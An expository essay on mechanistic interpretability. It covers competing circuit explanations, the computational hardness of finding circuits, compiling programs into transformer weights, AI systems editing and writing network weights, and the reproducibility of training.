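One reader might say the network does logic. The first neuron detects "at least one", the second detects "both", and the output is "at least one but not both". Another might say it does arithmetic. The first neuron adds the inputs, the second works out the carry, and the output is the last binary digit of the sum. Both accounts match the network's output for every possible input and give each neuron a sensible role.

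An experimenter could distinguish the logical account from the arithmetical one by setting the first neuron to 2 and the second to 0. On the logical account, "at least one but not both" is true, so the output should be 1. On the arithmetical account, the output should be 2, which is what the network gives. But no input puts the network in that state. Whether the two accounts are rivals or two descriptions of one mechanism depends on whether an explanation has to cover states that never occur in normal use.

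In 2025, Méloux and colleagues counted such alternatives in networks small enough for them to try every candidate. In one that had learned exclusive or, they searched for circuits and then interpreted them. They found 85 different circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, each with more than 500 valid interpretations on average. They also tried starting with an algorithm and looking for the parts of the network that carry it out, which gave 159 perfect matches.

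These counts may exaggerate the problem, because the exclusive-or task has only four possible inputs, and a task with more inputs would eliminate many of the candidates. But a bigger network has far more subsets of parts, and nobody can check them all. The dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms shows that researchers can disagree about which algorithm a network uses even when it has only one layer and they have studied it for years.

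*ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of brain simulations based on connectomes, also found that more than one small set of cells can usually sustain a given computation. It warns that a set that is enough in the simulation may not be one the animal needs. It also argues that overlap with a single reference circuit is a poor test of a search method. If two valid circuits have ten parts each and share four, their overlap is only 25% (4 of 16 distinct parts), so a method that found one would score badly if the other were the reference. The same criticism applies to tests that compare automatically found circuits in language models with the ones people found first.

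How much it matters which account of a mechanism is right depends on what the explanation is for. If two accounts predict the same result for every experiment anyone cares about, engineers can use either. But if only one predicts that the model will fail on some unusual input, they need to know which is right, and they can't find out by checking the accounts against past behaviour.

### The cost of finding a circuit

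Finding even one good circuit can be difficult. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so 2¹⁴⁴ (about 2 × 10⁴³) sets of heads might form a circuit, which is too many to test. The difficulty therefore depends on whether some cleverer method can always find a good circuit without testing every set.

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can check a proposed solution when the answer is yes. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most experts think that P and NP differ, because thousands of problems in NP have no known fast method despite many attempts to find one, but nobody has proved it. If P and NP do differ,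 no NP-hard problem has a fast method that solves every case.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied simple layered networks without attention. They proved that many natural problems about circuits are NP-hard, including finding the smallest set of neurons that can produce the network's output by itself. For many of these problems, even finding an approximate answer that is guaranteed to be close is hard.

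Networks with feedback can be even harder to analyse. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) considers the smallest set of nerve cells that can produce a behaviour when all the others are switched off. Finding this set is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but unlimited time. Finding a set within a modest factor of the smallest size is just as hard. The proof builds a small circuit that evaluates a very difficult logical formula as it runs, so even simulating the circuit to the end could take an impractically long time. Most behaviours that neuroscientists study are over within seconds, so the result probably has little bearing on them.

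Some of the claims about difficulty rest on stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. One such assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Any result that assumed the hypothesis has lost its support.

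The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis weakens part of the case for hardness. Adolfi and colleagues showed that many questions remain difficult even when some feature of the network or circuit is small. Results of this kind usually need an extra assumption, and one of the main reasons to believe that assumption was that the hypothesis implied it. The assumption could still be true. The NP-hardness results are unaffected, because a method can beat exponential time and still be far too slow. For example, a method that took 2^√n steps would need about 10³⁰ steps for n = 10,000.

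Even if P and NP differ, researchers may be able to find the circuits they want. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and proofs of it typically choose weights that encode a difficult puzzle. Training may never produce weights like that. Engineers routinely solve enormous logic problems when checking computer chips, although the general problem is NP-hard, because real cases have structure that their programs exploit. Adolfi and colleagues show how to translate some questions about circuits into a form that the same programs accept. This is a reason to try, but nobody has yet shown that large trained networks are among the easy cases.

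Adolfi and colleagues also define a less demanding target, the quasi-minimal circuit, which works but contains at least one neuron it can't do without. Finding one is easy. Researchers can put the neurons in any order and consider removing them one by one. The full network works and the empty one does not, so at some point a single removal must break it. To find such a point, they remove the first half of the neurons and test the network. If it still works, they search the second half of the order, and otherwise the first half. Repeating this for the 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 19 tests.

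The resulting circuit may still contain thousands of neurons that do nothing useful, since only one of its neurons has to be essential. A stricter goal is a locally minimal circuit, which stops working if it loses any one of its parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives methods guaranteed to find circuits of each kind. But a locally minimal circuit need not be the smallest. If part A can do a job alone, and parts B and C can do it only together, then B and C form a locally minimal circuit even though A is simpler. Which of the two a search finds may depend only on the order in which it removes parts, so reducing the computation a search needs does not make its answer unique.

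### From a signal to a mechanism

Some of these mistakes come from treating evidence for a modest claim as evidence for a stronger one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish five claims that each need their own evidence: that some part of a system contains certain information, that the system uses that information, that the part has a particular role in the computation, that the roles of different parts fit together in a particular way, and that this organisation is the same in other cases. They don't require researchers to establish these claims in order, and they expect later findings to change earlier conclusions, including which parts to study.

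A system can contain information that it does not use. Researchers can use activity in many areas of the visual system to tell what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Language models likewise contain information about grammar that their task does not require. To find out whether a system uses certain information, an experimenter has to remove or change that information and see whether later steps change as expected.

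Even a clear effect from disabling a part does not reveal what the part does. Zebra finches stop singing properly as soon as experimenters silence a certain brain region. But if the experimenters destroy the same region permanently, the birds sing badly for a while and then recover. The sudden silencing apparently disrupts other regions that normally receive its signals, so much of the immediate effect comes from that disruption. Someone who did only the first experiment might conclude that the region produces the song.

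Switching off an attention head in a language model can make the head look less important than it is, whereas the quick experiment in the finch made the region look more important than it was. Later components often take over the head's function, as GPT-2's backup heads did. Hu and colleagues call this self-repair. It happens while the model is processing the same prompt, so it doesn't involve learning. The amount of repair varies from one input to another, so no single correction will fix the problem. Hu and colleagues recommend stating beforehand what operation a part performs, then predicting where and when an intervention should have an effect, and what it should leave unchanged.

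Experiments with mice show how to investigate the way the roles of different parts fit together. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, cells in both halves of its brain maintain a pattern of activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its pattern was disturbed but soon recovered, whereas after they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the delay ended. Each side can therefore maintain the plan alone and restore it in the other. Neither recording from either side nor silencing only one could have shown this.

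When several mechanisms fit, the most helpful claim is the last one, that an organisation holds across cases. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that circuits in language models keep roughly the same algorithm during training and in models of different sizes, even when different heads carry it out. Separately trained sparse autoencoders can also learn different individual features that together cover the same broader set of directions. In the stomach simulations, a list of one circuit's synapse strengths would not have shown which of them mattered, but nearly every circuit with the normal rhythm had a weak synapse from LP to PY, as real lobsters do.

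## Building a network without training it, and training it again

By Lillicrap and Kording's standard, a researcher who understood a network could write down its weights without training it. This test is useful but imperfect. People can build a working system without understanding the original, as ARC did with its handmade network. They can also understand how a system looks up facts but be unable to build it because they don't have all the facts.

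### Rules written by hand

For several decades, many AI programs consisted largely of hand-written rules. Go programs contained patterns and advice from good players, and in 1998 very strong players could still beat the programs after giving them 25 to 30 free moves. AlphaGo, which learned from human games and from playing against itself, beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Computer vision shifted toward trained networks in 2012, when one won the annual contest on ImageNet photographs. With five guesses per photograph, it missed the right label 15.3% of the time, while the runner-up, which used hand-designed features, missed it 26.2% of the time. In machine translation, statistical methods replaced hand-written rules, and neural networks later replaced those methods.

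In the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, who had helped to develop temporal difference learning, argued that building human knowledge into a program usually helps at first. But over 70 years, he wrote, general methods that use more computation, mainly search and learning, have always overtaken this approach. His explanation is close to Lillicrap and Kording's. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advises researchers to build in only the methods that can discover such complexity.

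The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the networks that succeeded in vision apply the same small detectors everywhere in an image, because their designers knew that an object stays the same when it moves sideways. Learned systems also need far more data and electricity than children do. Brooks is right that human knowledge did not disappear, but it is now mostly in the architecture and the choice of data, which are part of the recipe, rather than in written descriptions of what a cat looks like.

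### Compiling a program into weights

Software can turn a known algorithm into a transformer. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. One operation selects the positions that satisfy a condition, as attention does. Another averages the values at those positions, and others transform each position separately, as the layers of ordinary neurons do. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) then wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that converts RASP programs into transformer weights.

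A program that counts how often each letter occurs in a word needs only two instructions: select every position with the same letter, then count the selected positions. For "hello" the answer is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. Attention computes averages, though, so the compiler needs a trick to make it count. It puts a marker before the word and makes every letter attend to the marker as well as to matching letters. Suppose matches and the marker get a score of 10 and everything else gets 0. Attention turns a score s into a share proportional to eˢ. For either "l", the marker and the two "l"s each count for e¹⁰, or about 22,026, and the other three letters count for 1 each, so the marker's share is

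22,026 / (3 × 22,026 + 3) ≈ 0.3333.

The marker carries the value 1 and all the letters carry 0, so the attention head outputs about 1/3. For "h", which matches only itself, it outputs 1/2. In general, the output for a letter that occurs n times is 1/(n + 1). A layer of neurons then converts 1/2 to 1, 1/3 to 2 and so on.

Every weight in a compiled network has a known purpose, which makes these networks good test cases for interpretability methods, like the chip Jonas and Kording used. But they are tiny. The published examples count tokens, sort short lists and check brackets. Tracr also gives each possible value of a variable its own place in the residual stream. The letter counter needs about 33 numbers per position: 26 for the letters, one for the marker, one for the fraction and five for the possible counts. With Open-1B's vocabulary, the tokens alone would need 128,256 numbers per position,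 whereas Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096. When Lindner and colleagues compressed compiled networks into fewer numbers, they had to use gradient descent, and the features began to overlap.

Engineers could presumably make the compiler produce smaller networks. The more serious problem is that nobody can write a RASP program for most of what a language model does, such as answering a letter of complaint.

### Extracting a program from weights

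Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) worked in the opposite direction in *Opening the AI Black Box*. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Their software then tried to turn each network into a Python program without human help.

Binary addition shows how this can work. Suppose a network reads one digit from each of two numbers, starting from the right, and must output the matching digit of the sum. At each step it adds the two digits and any carry, which gives 0, 1, 2 or 3. If the network has learned this cleanly, its hidden state will always be near one of four points. The software numbers the points and records which point comes next from each one, for each of the four possible pairs of digits. It then looks for a formula that fits this table of 16 entries. Here the new total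 is the sum of the two digits, plus 1 if the old total was at least 2, and the output is 1 when the new total is odd.

The software produced a correct program for 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, which could draw on the code in its training data, solved 30 , but it failed 13 of the tasks that the software solved. Neither solved 19 of the tasks.

Program extraction works only if the hidden state can be split into bits or whole numbers and the formula is short enough to find. It fails when a network stores continuous values or spreads its values irregularly. It also fails when too many variables interact, because the number of possible true-or-false functions grows extremely fast, from 256 for three bits to over four billion for five. A model that has learned about balloons is much less likely to meet either condition.

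### Changing 0.016% of a model

In November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) attracted a lot of attention with a more ambitious claim, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read and write the weights of other networks "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". In the paper's best-known experiment, Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model, and raised Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra changed only about 131,000 weights, or 0.016% of the model, and used no gradient descent on Qwen.

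In its "thinking" mode, where it writes out long reasoning before answering, Qwen repeated itself and reached the limit of 32,768 tokens on 93% of the problems. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs Astra's method from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with one passage of useful reasoning and one of repetitive reasoning. It ran them through Qwen and subtracted the average activity on the useful texts from the average on the repetitive ones. It then scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction u in the residual stream associated with looping.

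For some neurons, Astra then changed w, the list of numbers that the neuron adds to the residual stream, to

w − α(u·w)u,

where u·w is how far w points along u. If u is (1, 0) and w is (0.2, 0.7), then α = 1 gives (0, 0.7), so the neuron no longer pushes towards looping. With α = 6 the result is (−1, 0.7), and the neuron pushes away from it. On practice problems, applying α = 1 to every neuron in two layers raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, and α = 3 raised it to 48%. A random direction gave only 12.5%. The final edit used α = 6 on 64 neurons in each layer and reached 55%.

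The random control is good evidence that Astra had found something real about the cause of the loops. But Astra found the direction in 15 minutes by running the model, then spent about eight hours working out which neurons to change and by how much, mostly by trial and error. Barry treated that choice as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The edit had to push the looping tokens away from u and hardly move the others, while changing as little as possible. Solving this took a few minutes. The resulting edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's in the same test. When Barry also found the direction automatically, using a simple detector of repeated text, the score was 47.8%. Barry still relied on Astra's choice of layers.

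ZhiW (2026) showed in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that the edit is a special case of activation steering, a known way to change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activity. The prompt had also named looping as a possible problem. However, the short invented texts gave a much better direction than Qwen's own output did. Using them was a clever choice by Astra, and a method copied from the literature would not have included it.

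The gain in mathematics largely disappears when thinking mode is off, which is Qwen's default setting. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) gives figures from a replication:

| MATH-500 score | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 7.4% | 50.2% |
| Thinking off | 45.8% | 43.6% |

Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen could already do this mathematics and that the edit let it finish its answers. They also tried Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and Astra raised its score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. The case shows that an AI can diagnose one fault and then search for a good repair without needing to know much about how the model solves an equation.

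In other experiments, Astra did read raw weights without running anything. Honnibal (2026) complains in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that the original summary makes it easy to confuse these experiments with the Qwen result. Astra named the game that each of four small networks played, but Goedecke (2026) found in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that three lines of Python turn the weights into a picture from which a person could identify most of the games. Astra failed all four times it had to tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic.

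### Networks written from scratch

Takehi and colleagues also had Astra write whole networks, which is closer to Lillicrap and Kording's test. Maier (2026) reports the results in *Weight-Space Programming*. Astra's network for Breakout, a bat-and-ball game, scored 517 points, compared with 25 for a network that the researchers had trained by trial and error for 500 million steps. In Seaquest, Astra's network scored only about 60% as much as the trained network.

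For Go on a small 9×9 board, Astra wrote a network with 1.5 million weights. It won between 26% and 43% of games against a trained network of the same size when Astra could not test its work, and between 70% and 79% when Astra could run its network 50 times while writing it. The researchers built the opponent themselves and it played without search, so nobody knows how Astra's network would do against a proper Go program.

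Maier points out that Astra first designed an ordinary algorithm and then translated it into weights. For Breakout, the algorithm calculated where the ball would land and moved the bat there. For Go, it kept track of which groups of stones were close to capture. That makes Astra a more flexible compiler than Tracr, but its networks explain trained networks no better than ARC's handmade network does. Maier would have liked to see how the same algorithms perform as ordinary code, which would show whether the network form adds anything.

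In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a similar task with handwritten digits. Claude had to write code that set all 5,994 weights of an image classifier without fitting or search. After each of 50 attempts, it saw the loss, the accuracy and which digits the network had confused. In three runs, the final networks got 88% to 91% of new digits right, about what ordinary training reaches after 50 steps.

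Claude began with line detectors and hand-drawn templates of each digit, much as engineers did before deep learning. In the best run, this gave 71% accuracy, and 18 steps of adding and adjusting detectors raised it to 83%. Claude then spent a dozen steps measuring the strokes in the training images and rebuilt its classifier from the measurements, which raised accuracy to 89%. This is a small example of Sutton's lesson, with Claude as the expert. Its knowledge of what digits look like was enough for a mediocre classifier, and much of the later improvement came from the data.

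In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim went further and filled most of a language model directly from data. An AI-written program counted patterns in 31.8 billion tokens of text and stored them in tables, which make up 97% of the model's stored bytes. Ordinary training produced only the 103-million-parameter network that reads the tables. On new text, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among 46.4 equally likely words, compared with 52.1 for a model with as many trained parameters but no tables. Kim estimates that making the network 1.5 times larger would have helped about as much as adding the tables.

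These results fit the idea of a large store with a smaller program that reads it. Kim also added 10,000 facts in a separate layer without training, and 98.2% of the answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. But Kim built in the separation between the store and the program, and nobody wrote the program by hand. The tables also took up 97% of the space to do what a modest increase in trained weights would have done.

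Another approach is to train one network to write the weights of another. Li, Xu and colleagues do this in *End-to-End Synthesis of Neural Programs in Weight Space* for addition modulo any prime the user names. This avoids training a new network for each prime, but the knowledge of how to write the weights is then in the first network's own trained weights.

### Why software is easier to decompile

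In 2026, AI agents became very good at a related task, decompiling. Programmers write software as source code, and a compiler turns it into instructions for a processor. Decompiling recovers readable source code from those instructions, and people use it to study old games whose source is secret or lost. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the problems within four attempts in a test of reverse-engineering compiled programs. This might suggest that AI should be able to reverse-engineer large networks next.

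A compiled game is easier partly because people wrote its source as functions with separate jobs, and the compiler preserved much of that structure. An agent can also check its work exactly, by compiling its own version with the same compiler and comparing the result with the original byte by byte. A match doesn't necessarily reveal what the programmer typed, since "x + x" and "2 × x" may compile to the same instruction, but either is a correct description. An agent can therefore work through a game one function at a time and know when each is finished.

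Unlike the Tracr networks, a trained network never had a source of this kind. There may be no division into functions to recover, and a program extracted from the network will not normally compile back into the same weights. Researchers can only compare the program with the network by testing both on some of the possible inputs, since there are too many to try them all, or by looking for matching steps inside. If the program and the network disagree on a rare input, researchers have to decide whether the program is wrong or the network has made an error that a good explanation can ignore.

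A network's training recipe is, in one sense, its source code. Anyone can rerun Open-1B's training and check every bit of the result. This check is as exact as the one on a decompiled game, but it doesn't show which parts of the network do what.

### Training the same recipe again

Most people who repeat a training recipe aim for the same performance, not identical weights, which they usually could not get. A new random seed changes the starting weights and the order of the training text, so almost all the final weights differ. Some of the difference is trivial, because reordering neurons along with their connections does not change what the network computes. The 512 neurons in the modular addition network could be arranged in about 10¹¹⁶⁶ such orders.

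Other differences remain after allowing for order. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) found that only 1% to 5% of neurons in GPT-2 models trained from different seeds had counterparts that were consistently active on the same inputs. The course of training is much more repeatable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal et al., 2025) trained nine new versions of each of five small language models and found that loss, test scores and the stages of learning were highly consistent, except in a few runs that went wrong. Repeating a training recipe therefore reproduces the individual parts of a network much less reliably than the aggregate quantities that learning theory predicts.

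Models with similar scores can also behave differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the seed. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions. But on questions that required recognising, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The training data apparently contained too few such cases to determine how a model should treat them, so the results depended on the seed.

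Reproduction is even less certain when the training data is withheld. OpenAI never released the text it used for GPT-2, so Karpathy's nanoGPT trains on an imitation made by outsiders. On that imitation, OpenAI's GPT-2 has a loss of about 3.12 and nanoGPT's version reaches about 2.85. Karpathy's model isn't necessarily better, because OpenAI's also reaches about 2.85 after some further training on the same text. The comparison shows that the code works, but not whether the two models learned the same things from different collections of text.

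Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019 that a finished network's architecture and weights are not very useful beyond the exact task it already performs. The claim has held up poorly, since people routinely adapt open language models to new tasks. But they mostly do so by training the models further, so they still depend on the learning rule. Many companies now publish a model's weights and keep its training data secret. Without that data, people can't remove a group of documents and retrain the model to see which abilities disappear, or search for the text that caused a backdoor.

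Every highly capable language model so far has come from a recipe, and its builders did not need to know what mechanism training would produce. Writing weights directly requires an algorithm. Any algorithm that works will do, but people have had one only for fairly simple tasks. The model of the fly's motion detector needed both wiring from a real brain and training to set the unknown values. Principles and data are therefore enough for a builder who only wants a high average score. A builder who wants a version of BERT that correctly distinguishes who visited whom needs to either train many copies and test each one, or add examples that settle the question. Both methods work only if someone has already thought of the question. A good account of the mechanism could help with questions that nobody has thought of.
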